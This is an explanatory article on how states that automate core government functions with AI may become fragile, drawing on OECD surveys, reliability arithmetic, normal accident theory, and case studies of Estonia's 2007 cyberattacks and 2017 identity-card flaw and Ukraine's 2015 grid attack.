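# Systemic fragility of states that automate core government functions with AI early

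## How a state comes to depend on AI, and the ways that dependence can fail

Systemic fragility, in a government, is the risk that losing one part will stop or corrupt much of the state's work at once. This risk has become pressing because some governments are handing core work such as benefits, permits, registers, taxes and payments to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a few of them much sooner and faster than the rest. If many services come to run on the same few systems, an attack, an accident or an order from a supplier's home government could halt or distort them all at once. People disagree about whether early automation leaves a state more exposed, because digital systems have strengths that paper offices lack and governments that wait run risks of their own.

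### Core functions and degrees of automation

A core government function is work that the state cannot stop for long without harm: identity, registers, payments, taxes, benefits, emergency response and the courts. A register here means an official database whose entries have legal force, such as the land or population register. How long is too long depends on the function. A tax office can close for a weekend with little harm, but ambulance dispatch cannot stop for ten minutes.

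AI can be involved in government work at four levels, as in the handling of a claim for unemployment benefit. At the lowest level, the AI advises the official, for example by pointing out that a payslip is missing. At the second, it drafts a decision, which the official signs or rewrites. At the third, it decides the claim and a person reviews the result. At the highest, it acts without review, and can refuse the claim and stop payment before any official has seen the file.

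Governments make similar distinctions. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation, lists uses of a computer system that range from matching data and summarising a file, through recommending a decision, to making it. A system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The agency must also name someone, usually the minister or a senior official, who is ultimately responsible for the system's decisions.

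Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using other software, with little or no human approval of each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent consults an approver only at steps that carry some specified risk, while an observer can only watch.

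The paper mainly argues that designers choose how much autonomy to give a model, separately from what the model is capable of. They can set the same model to require its user's approval before every step or before none. A state's exposure therefore also depends on how much ministries choose to hand over in each service, not only on the progress of AI.

States sometimes hand over more to AI than they meant to. *Governing with AI*, a policy brief on AI in public administration by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, reports that Spanish police followed a program's risk scores in gender-based violence cases 95% of the time, instead of weighing them as one input among several. The figure doesn't measure how often the officers were right to agree. But in an office like that, a program that is formally only advisory may be making most of the decisions.

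### How far governments have gone

Most governments use AI somewhere, but few let it make decisions. The broadest recent survey is in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It found that 35 of the 36 member states it measured use AI in at least one area of government.

| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 | Countries using AI, 2025 |
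|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | no data | 12 of 36 (33%) |

A country needs only one use of AI to count in this table, so the percentages show how common AI use is across countries but little about how heavily each country relies on it. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, mostly assists staff. In 20 of the 36 countries it helps public servants with tasks such as drafting and searching, and in 15 it produces reports or summaries for people who then decide. The 2025 figures cover 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and exclude Germany and the United States.

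US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the federal inventory for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the earlier total at roughly 2,133, which would make the rise about 69%. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 had reached a pilot or gone into service. FedScoop, a trade publication, reports that most were still in pilots or at an earlier stage, though more had moved into daily operation. Europe looks similar. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses, of which 58% were still planned, in pilots or in development.

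The fragility argument therefore applies to a small group of states for now. The United Arab Emirates, which plans to put AI agents into half of its government, is the most extreme case. Controls lag behind use even among the cautious majority. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before an AI system goes live, and 11 audit such systems afterwards.

### What an AI-run service stands on

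At least seven things have to work before a person who applies online for housing benefit gets an answer. There must be power, a network, and a data centre to run the software. An identity system has to confirm who the applicant is, and registers have to supply their address, household and income. The AI model has to process this information and produce a decision. Staff have to be able to notice and fix faults in any of these layers.

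Six of the seven dependencies existed before AI, so failures of ordinary digital government, some of them nearly twenty years old, are evidence by analogy about AI-run states. The analogy is close for power, networks, data centres, identity systems and registers. It is weaker for staff, whose work changes once a model makes the decisions, and it gives little guidance about the model itself.

Governments obtain models in two main ways. Many use commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or Mistral's Le Chat, which normally run on computers that the supplier controls, and the supplier can withdraw access to them. Others run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers. A supplier cannot easily take back files that a ministry already holds, but the ministry needs suitable hardware to run them. Only 13 of the 36 governments that the OECD surveyed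 reported using the specialised chips on which large models usually run.

Agencies increasingly share the older layers. The OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) describes a move from separate systems for each agency to shared systems for identity, payments, registers and data exchange. Thirty of 36 countries have a government-wide system for exchanging data, and in 23 of those more than half of central institutions use it. Italy's connects over 9,000 bodies. Sharing cuts costs and spares people from giving the same details to several offices. It can also create a single point of failure, a component whose loss would stop many services at once. Much of that risk depends on the design. Japan's network, for example, passes personal data between agencies without storing it, so the records stay spread across the bodies that hold them.

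Any of these layers can fail in two ways. In an availability failure, the system is down or nobody can reach it. In an integrity failure, the system runs, but its data or decisions are wrong. People notice an availability failure within minutes, because screens freeze and telephones ring. An integrity failure can go unnoticed for months, because letters and payments still go out on time, even though some go to the wrong people. Automation also makes integrity failures larger, because a system can make many inaccurate decisions in a short period, a risk that OPC lists. In an interview for *Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises* (Horton, 2026), Jay Bangle, chief technology officer of the consultancy TPXimpact, draws a related distinction. He says cyber resilience deals with breaches, outages and recovery, while AI also raises the question of whether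 a running system stays within acceptable bounds and whether people can step in quickly when it does not.

The remedies differ too. The standard response to an availability failure is failover, which means switching to a standby system that takes over the failed system's work. Failover does not correct false entries in a register if the standby has been copying them.

### Two calculations

Simple arithmetic shows why long chains of components are a problem and why backups often disappoint.

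Suppose a service works only while all five of its components work, and each is available 99.9% of the time. Each component is then down for just under 9 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the components fail independently, all five are up about 99.5% of the time (0.999^5), so the service is down for about 44 hours a year. If the seven layers in the housing-benefit example each met the same standard, that service would be down for about 61 hours a year, or two and a half days, even though every supplier had kept its promise of 99.9%. These totals don't show whether the downtime comes as hundreds of short interruptions or one long one. For a core government function, the recovery time, meaning how long a service is down before it works again, matters more than the total.

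Suppose the state has two systems, each able to carry the service alone and each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%, which is about 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a cause that strikes both at once, that cause alone takes out the pair 0.1% of the time. The remaining downtime, 0.9% for each system, overlaps by chance for another 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year, roughly eleven times as much. A third system of the same kind would hardly help, since the shared cause would take it down as well.

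In what engineers call a common-mode failure, one cause disables several components at once, including those meant to back each other up. Régis and colleagues recall that in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at hospitals, emergency services and government agencies. An agency that relied on two Windows servers in different cities would have lost both if both were running the update.

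Both calculations assume that failures happen by chance, but an attacker deliberately looks for a shared cause. If two data centres depend on the same login system, an attacker will target that system, and the assumption that only a tenth of failures have a common origin becomes far too optimistic.

### The fragility argument

The case against early automation rests on four premises.

1. Early automation concentrates functions. Work that once went on in many separate offices moves onto a few shared systems.
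2. Adversaries can reach the concentrated parts, whether over the network, by physical attack or through the supplier.
3. The old way of working disappears, so nothing stands ready to take over.
4. A state in this condition is easier to coerce or paralyse than it was before.

Proponents of the claim about concentration can point to the shared platforms already described and to the market behind them. Régis and colleagues write that in most governments the work depends on a few AI models, data centres or cloud companies. They say the suppliers are mainly in the United States and China, and call the resulting dependence a political vulnerability. This dependence also bears on reach, since a foreign government with authority over a supplier may not need to break into a state's systems to affect them.

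Manual fallback means people doing the work without the automated system, by phone, paper, hand-operated equipment or simple office tools. It can disappear as offices close, forms go out of print, and staff lose the skill. Outsourcing can speed this up. The OECD warns that governments which buy AI instead of building their own expertise may lose so much capacity that they can no longer judge what vendors are selling them.

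Timing matters because governments tend to add safeguards after a service is already running. Régis and colleagues argue that short political cycles favour visible modernisation over preparedness and leave recovery plans incomplete or untested. A government that automates early also has fewer accidents elsewhere to learn from.

The premises depend on one another. If manual fallback survives, an attack on a concentrated system makes government slower and more expensive for some weeks, but gives the attacker much less leverage. If adversaries cannot reach the system, accidents can still happen, but nobody can use them as threats. To coerce a state rather than only paralyse it, an opponent must be able to start the harm and credibly offer to stop it.

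### Perrow on accidents, Schneider on dependence

Much of the theory behind the worry about concentration comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls writing a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluding that the plant's organisation played a large part in it. Two properties mattered, interactive complexity and tight coupling, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, in sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. In a system with both properties, two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before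 anyone can step in. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it will happen sooner or later in such a system, even when everyone tries hard to be safe.

Joined-up government, in which institutions share data, can spread errors between them. In an OECD example, information about a child's birth can flow automatically to every relevant institution, so the parents deal with the state only once. A mistaken entry would reach the same institutions. When clerks copied details from form to form, the process was slow and annoying, but each copy gave someone a chance to notice that the dates made no sense.

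In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the book that made the theory famous, Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues retell the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A standby data centre needs synchronisation software, switching rules and a second set of access rights, each of which can fail in its own way, and the calculation for two backups omits these failures.

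Perrow preferred modular designs, in which parts can fail without bringing down the rest. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011), he applied this idea to computing and observed that companies like integrated designs because they are often cheaper and faster to build. In *Communications of the ACM*, he argued for shrinking concentrated targets in general, and he counted American departments' dependence on one company's software among them.

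Normal accident theory covers less than its reputation suggests. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because managers there had ignored warnings or cut corners. For the same reason, the theory would not cover a government data centre that burned down for lack of maintenance. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, with separate sectors, limited handovers and ample distance between aircraft. Software can be redesigned in a similar way. Perrow cites a study in which a major rewrite left the Mozilla program more modular than Linux. He also conceded that the internet had stayed a "remarkably robust distributed system" despite the faulty code running on it.

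The part of the theory that deals with adversaries comes from Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer. Her *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) sorts armed forces by how much they rely on digital technology. A digitally independent force hardly uses it, a digitally enabled force fights better with it but can fight without it, and a digitally dependent force has given up the ability to fight without it. One of her examples is an anti-aircraft missile system whose makers advertised a 50% chance of destroying the target with the old analogue radar and between 72% and 99% with the digital upgrade. But the upgraded radar can be attacked over the network, and crews who train only on its clear displays may lose the ability to detect manually that someone is feeding them false targets.

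Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox, in which the technology that makes a force dominant also gives its opponents a target worth attacking first. A weaker enemy has reason to strike the networks early because it cannot win otherwise, and the stronger side, knowing this, has reason to strike before it does. In her scheme, the most stable position is the middle one, where a force is digitally enabled but has low vulnerability. This requires paying for back-up procedures, and for training in them, which looks wasteful in every year when nothing goes wrong. In a scholarly version, Schneider adds that greater centralisation and reliance on data could push towards instability.

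Only part of this paradox applies to a benefits office. A weaker opponent plausibly has the same incentive to attack its networks, but the stronger side's incentive to strike first applies to armies, since a civilian agency has no means of attack. Schneider extends the paradox to civilian life with three events from one day in July 2015, when a router fault grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights, a software problem halted the New York Stock Exchange for four hours and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website broke down. None of these was an attack, so they show dependence on networks but little about what an enemy could gain from it.

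Her distinction between enabled and dependent is the more useful idea to borrow. It is separate from the four degrees of automation. A permit office where AI agents act without review is digitally enabled if trained clerks can take over tomorrow with paper forms. An office where the AI only drafts letters is dependent if nobody there can write one any more.

### The case for the digital state

Defenders of early automation start by pointing out that a fire, a flood or an occupying army can permanently destroy a paper register, because it exists in only one place or a few. A state can copy a digital register overnight, move it across a border and repair it from an earlier version. Some states have arranged for this in advance. A data embassy is a set of servers in another country that hold copies of a state's critical data, under that state's control and protected by treaty. A digital embassy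 is broader and can also run live services or supply computing power for AI.

Cloud computing, which rents out processing power over a network, can also absorb a sudden rush of claims, whereas an office cannot triple its trained clerks in a week. The OECD reports that cloud-based backup and recovery let governments restore services faster after outages and cyber incidents. When public offices shut during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments made years of technological change in weeks or months and kept paying and serving people, according to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*. In that crisis, in-person service was the single point of failure and digital services were the fallback, but power, networks and data centres kept working.

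On this view, concentration is a design fault that governments can correct without giving up automation. Régis and colleagues recommend using several suppliers, systems that can move between them, and tested fallback procedures. They also point to X-Road, an Estonian-led data-exchange system that links decentralised databases and is now used in 20 countries. They advise against building everything in-house, because that can create new single points of failure inside the government. They do not consider waiting safe either, because a state that falls far behind the private sector also loses public confidence.

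A copy of the land register lets a state restore ownership records, but not issue permits or decide appeals. To do those, the state also needs the identity system, the model, the computers to run it and people who know how the parts fit together. Each of these must be out of reach of whatever disabled the original system.

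## Estonia: the attacks of 2007 and the identity-card flaw of 2017

Estonia moved much of its government online before most other states did. In spring 2007 attackers flooded its websites with traffic for three weeks, and in 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about two-thirds of its identity cards. Neither case involved AI, but the network attacked in 2007 and the identity system found to be flawed in 2017 are closely analogous to those of an AI-run state.

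### How digital Estonia was in 2007

In 2007 Estonia had 1.3 million people and more than 150 public information systems, which offered over 1,000 electronic services. More than 450 public bodies used the data-exchange system X-Road every day. Banking was even more digital than government, with about 95% of transactions made electronically. Estonia had also become the first country to let people vote over the internet, in its local elections of October 2005.

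Even so, the country was less digital than its reputation suggested. About half of people aged 16 to 74 used the internet, and 48% of households had a connection at home. Estonian law had treated digital signatures as equal to handwritten ones since 2000, but only 70,000 people had ever made one. Agencies were already cutting back paper forms and other offline channels, which served as the manual fallback, before most of the population had moved online.

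### Three weeks of attacks

The attacks grew out of a dispute over a war memorial. The government planned to move the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet monument to the victory over Nazi Germany, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many Estonians associated the statue with Soviet occupation, while many Russian speakers saw it as a tribute to the war dead. The Russian government objected angrily to the move. On 26 April 2007, the authorities fenced off the site, and a protest turned into two nights of riots in which one person died. Attacks on government and news websites began late on 27 April.

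A denial-of-service attack makes a website unreachable by sending it more requests than its server's processing power or network connection can handle, so ordinary visitors get an error message. In a distributed attack, the requests come from many computers at once, usually a botnet, which is a network of machines that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely. Defenders struggle to filter out this traffic because it looks much like genuine visits, according to *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The attacker does not have to break into the server, and a flood of requests alone gives no access to its data.

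The first attacks were crude. People on Russian-language forums posted instructions for using an ordinary Windows machine to send "pings", short messages that test whether a computer is reachable. Later they shared files that sent the pings automatically. From 30 April the attacks were better coordinated and used large botnets. The worst wave began at 11 p.m. on 8 May, which was midnight in Moscow and the start of Russia's Victory Day holiday. The Finnish security company F-Secure also saw a large botnet strike just after midnight, following three calm days.

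| Target | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hansapank, the largest bank | Online banking offline | About 1.5 hours on 9 May and 2 hours on 10 May |
| SEB Eesti Ühispank, the second-largest bank | Online banking offline | About 1.5 hours on 15 May, longer for customers abroad |
| Government and other websites | Up to 58 sites down at once on 9 May | Varied, in waves until 18 May |
| Domain name servers, which turn web addresses into the numbers computers use | Service disrupted in parts of the country | Briefly, several times from 30 April to 18 May |
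| Emergency number 112 | Calls blocked | Briefly |

The two banks together held 75% to 80% of the market, so much of the country could not pay bills online during those hours. But the blocked emergency line was potentially the most dangerous failure, because someone calling an ambulance cannot wait two hours as a bank's customers can.

### How Estonia defended itself

Estonia's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-EE), a small public body, coordinated the defence with internet providers, banks and colleagues abroad. By 10 May they had raised the capacity of the government's networks to several times the normal level. Providers filtered out hostile traffic as they learned to recognise it. The Police Board replaced its website with a single plain page that was much easier to serve.

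Most of the hostile traffic came from abroad, so providers also reduced the capacity of the connections into Estonia, and the banks restricted access for customers in other countries. This blocked part of the attack but also many genuine users. People inside Estonia regained access to their accounts sooner, but Estonians abroad could not reach theirs. The government also had trouble reaching foreign journalists, who relied on its online briefing room because few international media had staff in the country.

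The defence improved quickly. On 15 May a botnet of about 85,000 computers attacked government sites from noon until midnight, and the extra capacity absorbed the traffic without serious trouble.

Estonia could cut itself off in this way because the services its residents needed ran on servers inside the country. A government that rents computing power or AI models from a foreign cloud could not do the same without losing access to the systems it runs there.

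### Measured effects and later legend

Later accounts often make the attacks sound far more destructive. NATO StratCom COE writes that they "nearly blocked Estonia's access to the internet completely" and puts the cost in the billions of euros, without giving a source. That figure isn't credible, because Estonia's whole economy produced about €16 billion in 2007, or less than €1 billion over the three weeks of the attacks, and most of it carried on as usual. By 2009 none of the organisations attacked had published its losses.

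Measurements from the time suggest a serious but not extraordinary attack. In *Estonia Under Russian Cyber Attack?*, José Nazario of the security company Arbor Networks said that the company had counted 128 separate attacks in two weeks. Many lasted less than an hour, but some lasted more than ten. At the peak, traffic from abroad to government institutions was nearly 400 times its normal level, a ratio that reflects how little traffic these sites usually had as much as the size of the attack. On a mailing list for network operators, Woodcock (2007) put the attack at 4 million packets (small units of data) a second. Another message in that discussion (2007) listed 82 attacks above that rate, all seen by a single internet provider. Nazario (2008) pointed out in *Political DDoS* that Estonia was not the first political target.

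The state's vital databases and registers kept working throughout. The attackers did not target transport and energy systems, and television stayed on the air. There is no public evidence that Estonia lost any data. One hacker broke into the website of the governing Reform Party and posted a forged apology in Russian under the prime minister's name. Some analysts suspected that the floods of traffic were a cover for espionage, but no public evidence confirms this.

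It is only partly known who was responsible for the attacks. Foreign minister Urmas Paet said on 1 May that some came from computers in Russian government agencies, including the president's office. The Kremlin denied involvement and pointed out that internet addresses can be faked. Hackers might also have taken over the machines. Arbor could neither confirm nor deny that the Russian government was behind the traffic, which came from computers in well over a hundred countries. Konstantin Goloskokov, an activist in the pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi, later said that he had taken part, but the methods he described match only some of the attacks. By August 2009 the courts had convicted one person, a 20-year-old from Tallinn who had attacked the Reform Party's site.

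NATO StratCom COE argues that the attacks were very likely part of a coordinated campaign, citing their precise timing and other simultaneous pressure on Estonia, such as the sudden closure of rail links for "repairs". The timing is good evidence that someone organised and paid for the later waves, but weaker evidence that the Russian state did so, although Russia's refusal to help the investigation protected whoever was responsible. Estonian law also hindered the investigation. Investigators could use surveillance to gather communications data only for crimes that carried at least three years in prison, and the maximum for these computer crimes was one year.

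If the attacks were meant to force Estonia to back down, they failed. The government reopened the memorial at the cemetery on 30 April, three days after the attacks began, and left it there. Because Russia denied involvement, nobody could offer to end the attacks in return for a concession.

### The flaw in the identity card

By 2017, far more depended on digital identity. Estonians used the chip in their identity cards to log in to public and private services, sign contracts and vote. The chip holds private keys, which are secret numbers that should never leave it. Each private key has a matching public key, and an official electronic document called a certificate confirms that the public key belongs to the cardholder. A bank or ministry uses the public key to check that a signature came from the right card.

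The cards used a method called RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, each about 300 digits long in the Estonian cards. Multiplying the primes is easy, but if the chip has chosen primes of that size at random, nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product.

These chips did not choose them freely enough. To save time, software from the chip's manufacturer, the German company Infineon, built each prime p from a formula:

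p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed number that anyone can work out, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a were random. M was so large that it left little room for variation, so the primes came from a tiny fraction of those the chip could have used. An attacker could try possible values of a, using a shortcut that greatly reduced their number, and then recover the rest of the prime with a known technique called Coppersmith's method. This required only the public key, not the card or its PIN. The Czech researchers who found the flaw estimated that breaking one key of the length Estonia used would take up to about $40,000 of rented computing. Breaking every card in the country would therefore have been too expensive, but an attacker could have afforded to target a minister or a company director.

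The best account of the government's response is Carmichael's *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia* (2025), which is based on interviews with ten officials who took part in decisions during four crises. The flaw affected about two-thirds of Estonian cards, or several hundred thousand, and Austria and Spain used the same technology. Infineon's software was one component of a card that Gemalto produced and the Estonian police issued. Banks, ministries and the electoral service ran separate systems, but all of them relied on the same signatures, so the flaw could have made them all fail together, in a common-mode failure. Failover to a second data centre would not have helped, because it would have accepted the same forged signatures.

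### Replacing the keys

The State Information System Authority (RIA), which runs much of Estonia's shared digital infrastructure, tried to exploit the flaw and searched criminal marketplaces for signs that others had done so. Six days after the researchers' warning, Prime Minister Jüri Ratas disclosed the flaw at a press conference. Local elections were due in October, and some officials wanted to drop internet voting. The government kept it, and Carmichael reports that use of internet voting did not fundamentally change.

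If the government left the certificates valid, someone might forge signatures, but suspending them at once would lock hundreds of thousands of people out of online services. It kept the cards in use for about two months while RIA and its partners prepared a replacement.

They could not repair the chips' method of choosing primes, but the chips could also use elliptic-curve cryptography, which does not need such primes. Cardholders obtained new keys and certificates online or at a police office. In early November the government suspended the certificates on cards that people had not yet updated. There were queues and technical glitches. A tool for exploiting the flaw appeared for sale on the dark web only after the decision to suspend the certificates.

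Mobile-ID, a separate form of digital identity, kept working throughout because its keys, which are stored on the SIM card in a person's phone, did not come from the faulty software. People who had it could log in and sign as before, and voters could also use a paper ballot. But Mobile-ID was only a partial backup. Signing up required a special SIM card and normally a working identity card, so it mainly helped people who already had it.

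Carmichael's interviewees regard the episode as a success because nobody exploited the flaw before the fix. But they are judging their own decisions, and the absence of known misuse is weak evidence that none occurred. A signature forged with a recovered key would be an integrity failure, unlike the outages of 2007. It would pass every technical check and might be discovered only when someone disputed a contract they had never signed. It would also cast doubt on genuine signatures, since anyone who regretted a deal could claim that their signature was forged.

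### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Estonia escaped the 2017 flaw by moving away from one supplier's faulty software. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Changing supplier cannot remove these flaws, because every product that uses an affected method has them.

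The companies did not name the methods, so their statement is not evidence that any particular country's identity cards are unsafe. They said there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They support the US government's call to adopt these standards faster and plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

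On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called for the most sensitive government systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that this surprised him and that the available post-quantum methods are all relatively new. A rushed change could therefore introduce new weaknesses.

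Estonia's timetable is slower. Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026) reports that the police expect to be ready to move identity cards to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030. The article covers the reaction to the NSA's warning, not to the companies' statement. Liis Valk, who heads the police identity bureau, said that cards already issued remain secure and valid until they expire. The government was to discuss the cost of a faster change.

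Part of the difference is physical. A company can update its servers centrally, but identity keys sit on chips in people's wallets and phones. Estonia began issuing a new generation of cards only in June 2026, under an eight-year contract with the French company Thales, according to WebWire's *Estonia raises the bar for secure digital identity in Europe*. Separately, new European Union rules require Mobile-ID users to replace their SIM cards by 19 May 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Estonian operators upgrade SIMs for new mobile ID standards*. In 2017 Estonia could replace keys within weeks because its chips already supported a second method. Otherwise it would have had to replace the cards themselves.

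### Better target or better defender

The 2007 attacks led to lasting changes. Estonia published its first national cybersecurity strategy in 2008, one of the earliest anywhere, and gave the main responsibility to a civilian ministry instead of the military. RIA gained the power to audit other public bodies. Volunteers formed a cyber unit within the Estonian Defence League, and two universities started master's programmes in cybersecurity. NATO's cyber defence centre opened in Tallinn in 2008, although Estonia had proposed it before the attacks. Estonia had stored copies of data abroad since 2005 and later set up servers for them in Luxembourg.

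These changes helped in 2017, when RIA led the response, but they did not convince everyone that a serious failure was possible. Earlier that year a national exercise had simulated a flaw in the identity card, and one of Carmichael's interviewees recalled that the officials responsible for the card had insisted this would never happen.

A better test came in August 2022, when Estonia removed a Soviet tank from display in the border town of Narva and attackers responded with the largest denial-of-service attacks since 2007. The trigger and method were much the same as in 2007, but officials told Carmichael that the effects felt less severe. They credited investment, closer work with companies and better technology for handling floods of traffic. That technology had improved around the world, so Estonia's own reforms explain only part of the difference.

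The dispute over the statue caused the attacks of 2007, not early digitisation, and similar attacks soon hit countries that were much less digital. In January 2009 an attack took almost 80% of Kyrgyzstan's internet traffic offline, yet most people there hardly noticed because few of them had access, according to NATO StratCom COE. Estonia's technical failure was smaller but mattered more to its people. In that sense its early start made it a better target, but also gave it the specialists and working relationships that kept the outages short. The identity card is a harder case, because the state had come to depend on it more even as it got better at defending it. In 2017 Estonia relied on foreign researchers to discover the flaw and on chips that happened to support another method.

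## Ukraine's power grid: attacks on automated control and the return to manual switching

In December 2015 attackers went further than those who had flooded Estonia's websites in 2007 and made services unreachable. They took control of systems at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, switched off substations and cut power to about 225,000 households and businesses. This was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. The companies did not use AI, but few cases show as clearly what happens when an enemy uses automation to shut down a service and staff have to return to manual work.

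### How a control room switches power

A distribution company takes electricity from the national transmission lines and delivers it to customers through substations, which lower the voltage. Each substation has circuit breakers, large switches that stop the current when open and let it flow when closed. Dispatchers in a control room watch the network and operate breakers remotely through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system.

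Losing this system does not by itself cut anyone's power. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis from a security training organisation, points out that the breakers stay in position and current keeps flowing, so someone has to open the breakers to cause a blackout.

The companies' automation helped the attackers do this. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), suggests that the three companies were attractive targets because their dispatchers could open breakers remotely at many substations.

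### Months of preparation

The attackers first sent company staff emails with infected Word and Excel documents. E-ISAC estimates that they had access more than six months before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes an even earlier email, which one of the companies received in May 2014, as a likely way in. The attackers then stole passwords and used the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the control systems. Each company used a different control system, so the attackers had to learn three.

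They hit all three companies within half an hour, starting at about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe operators watching cursors move across their screens and shut down substations. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. E-ISAC counted at least 27 affected substations but thought the true number was higher. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had reported 30 on its own, and Idaho National Laboratory later put the total at over 50.

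E-ISAC and SANS concluded that the attackers caused the blackout by opening the breakers themselves with the companies' normal control software, and that malicious software, which early reports had blamed, only helped them get in and delay repairs. The control systems were running and carried out commands from users with valid passwords. This was an integrity failure, and it caused an availability failure for everyone who lost power.

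The main facts are well established, though much of the evidence comes from interviews. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, American investigators spoke to staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not review the technical evidence themselves, though SANS researchers saw some of it. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia shortly after the attack, and the US government did so publicly in a 2021 update to the alert. RIA's *Ukraine war* (2025) attributes the attack to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

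### Attacks on recovery

The attackers put much of their effort into slowing the repair.

| What the attackers did | How it hindered recovery |
|---|---|
| Wiped workstations and servers | Dispatchers could not see the state of the network or send commands |
| Disabled the converters that link control rooms to substation equipment | Even a repaired workstation could not operate the breakers |
| Scheduled backup power supplies to switch off | A control centre lost its own electricity during the blackout |
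| Flooded a call centre with thousands of calls | Customers could not report outages or get information |

E-ISAC calls the wiping and the damage to the converters "amplifying attacks" because they prolonged a blackout that the attackers had already caused. Staff could not repair the converters because the attackers had overwritten their built-in software. E-ISAC first thought the calls were meant to hide the extent of the blackout from the companies, but later considered it more likely that they were meant to frustrate customers.

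### Why recovery took hours

Despite this sabotage, field crews could still drive to the substations, switch the equipment from automatic to manual mode and close the breakers by hand, and they did. SANS reports that they restored all services in three to six hours. Kyivoblenergo's customers had power again by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the attack began.

The crews could do this because the attackers had damaged computers and communications equipment but left the breakers, transformers and power lines intact. The breakers still allowed local operation, and the companies had enough staff who knew how to use them. In Schneider's terms for armed forces, the companies were digitally enabled but not yet digitally dependent. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way. This is an expert judgement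 that cannot be tested with the Ukrainian case.

Circumstances also limited the harm from the blackout. Sobczak and Behr report that the weather was unusually mild for December and that Ukrainian hospitals and key government buildings kept backup generators as standard practice. Many residents had lived with electricity rationing for much of the 1990s. The blackout was small by national standards, and E-ISAC rated its effect on the country's power system as low.

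The number of substations attacked matters because a company has a limited number of crews to restore them manually. Suppose it has 20 crews, and each needs an hour to reach a substation and restore it. They could restore 50 substations in three hours, but 500 would take them 25 hours. Attacking ten times as many substations does not necessarily take the attacker ten times as much work, particularly if software does the switching.

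### Months without automatic control

Power returned the same evening, but more than two months later staff were still operating the substations by hand. The companies could not trust their networks enough to resume remote control, and they had lost equipment that linked the control rooms to the breakers. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that some locations went without automated control for a year or more.

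Customers therefore had power back within about six hours, but the control system in some places took more than a thousand times as long to recover. During those months the companies had to send people out to do work that dispatchers had done from a desk. Any further failure would also have been riskier, because dispatchers could no longer see the whole network. A government that plans for manual fallback has to budget for this longer period too, because staff who can manage a few days of emergency work may not be able to keep it up for a year.

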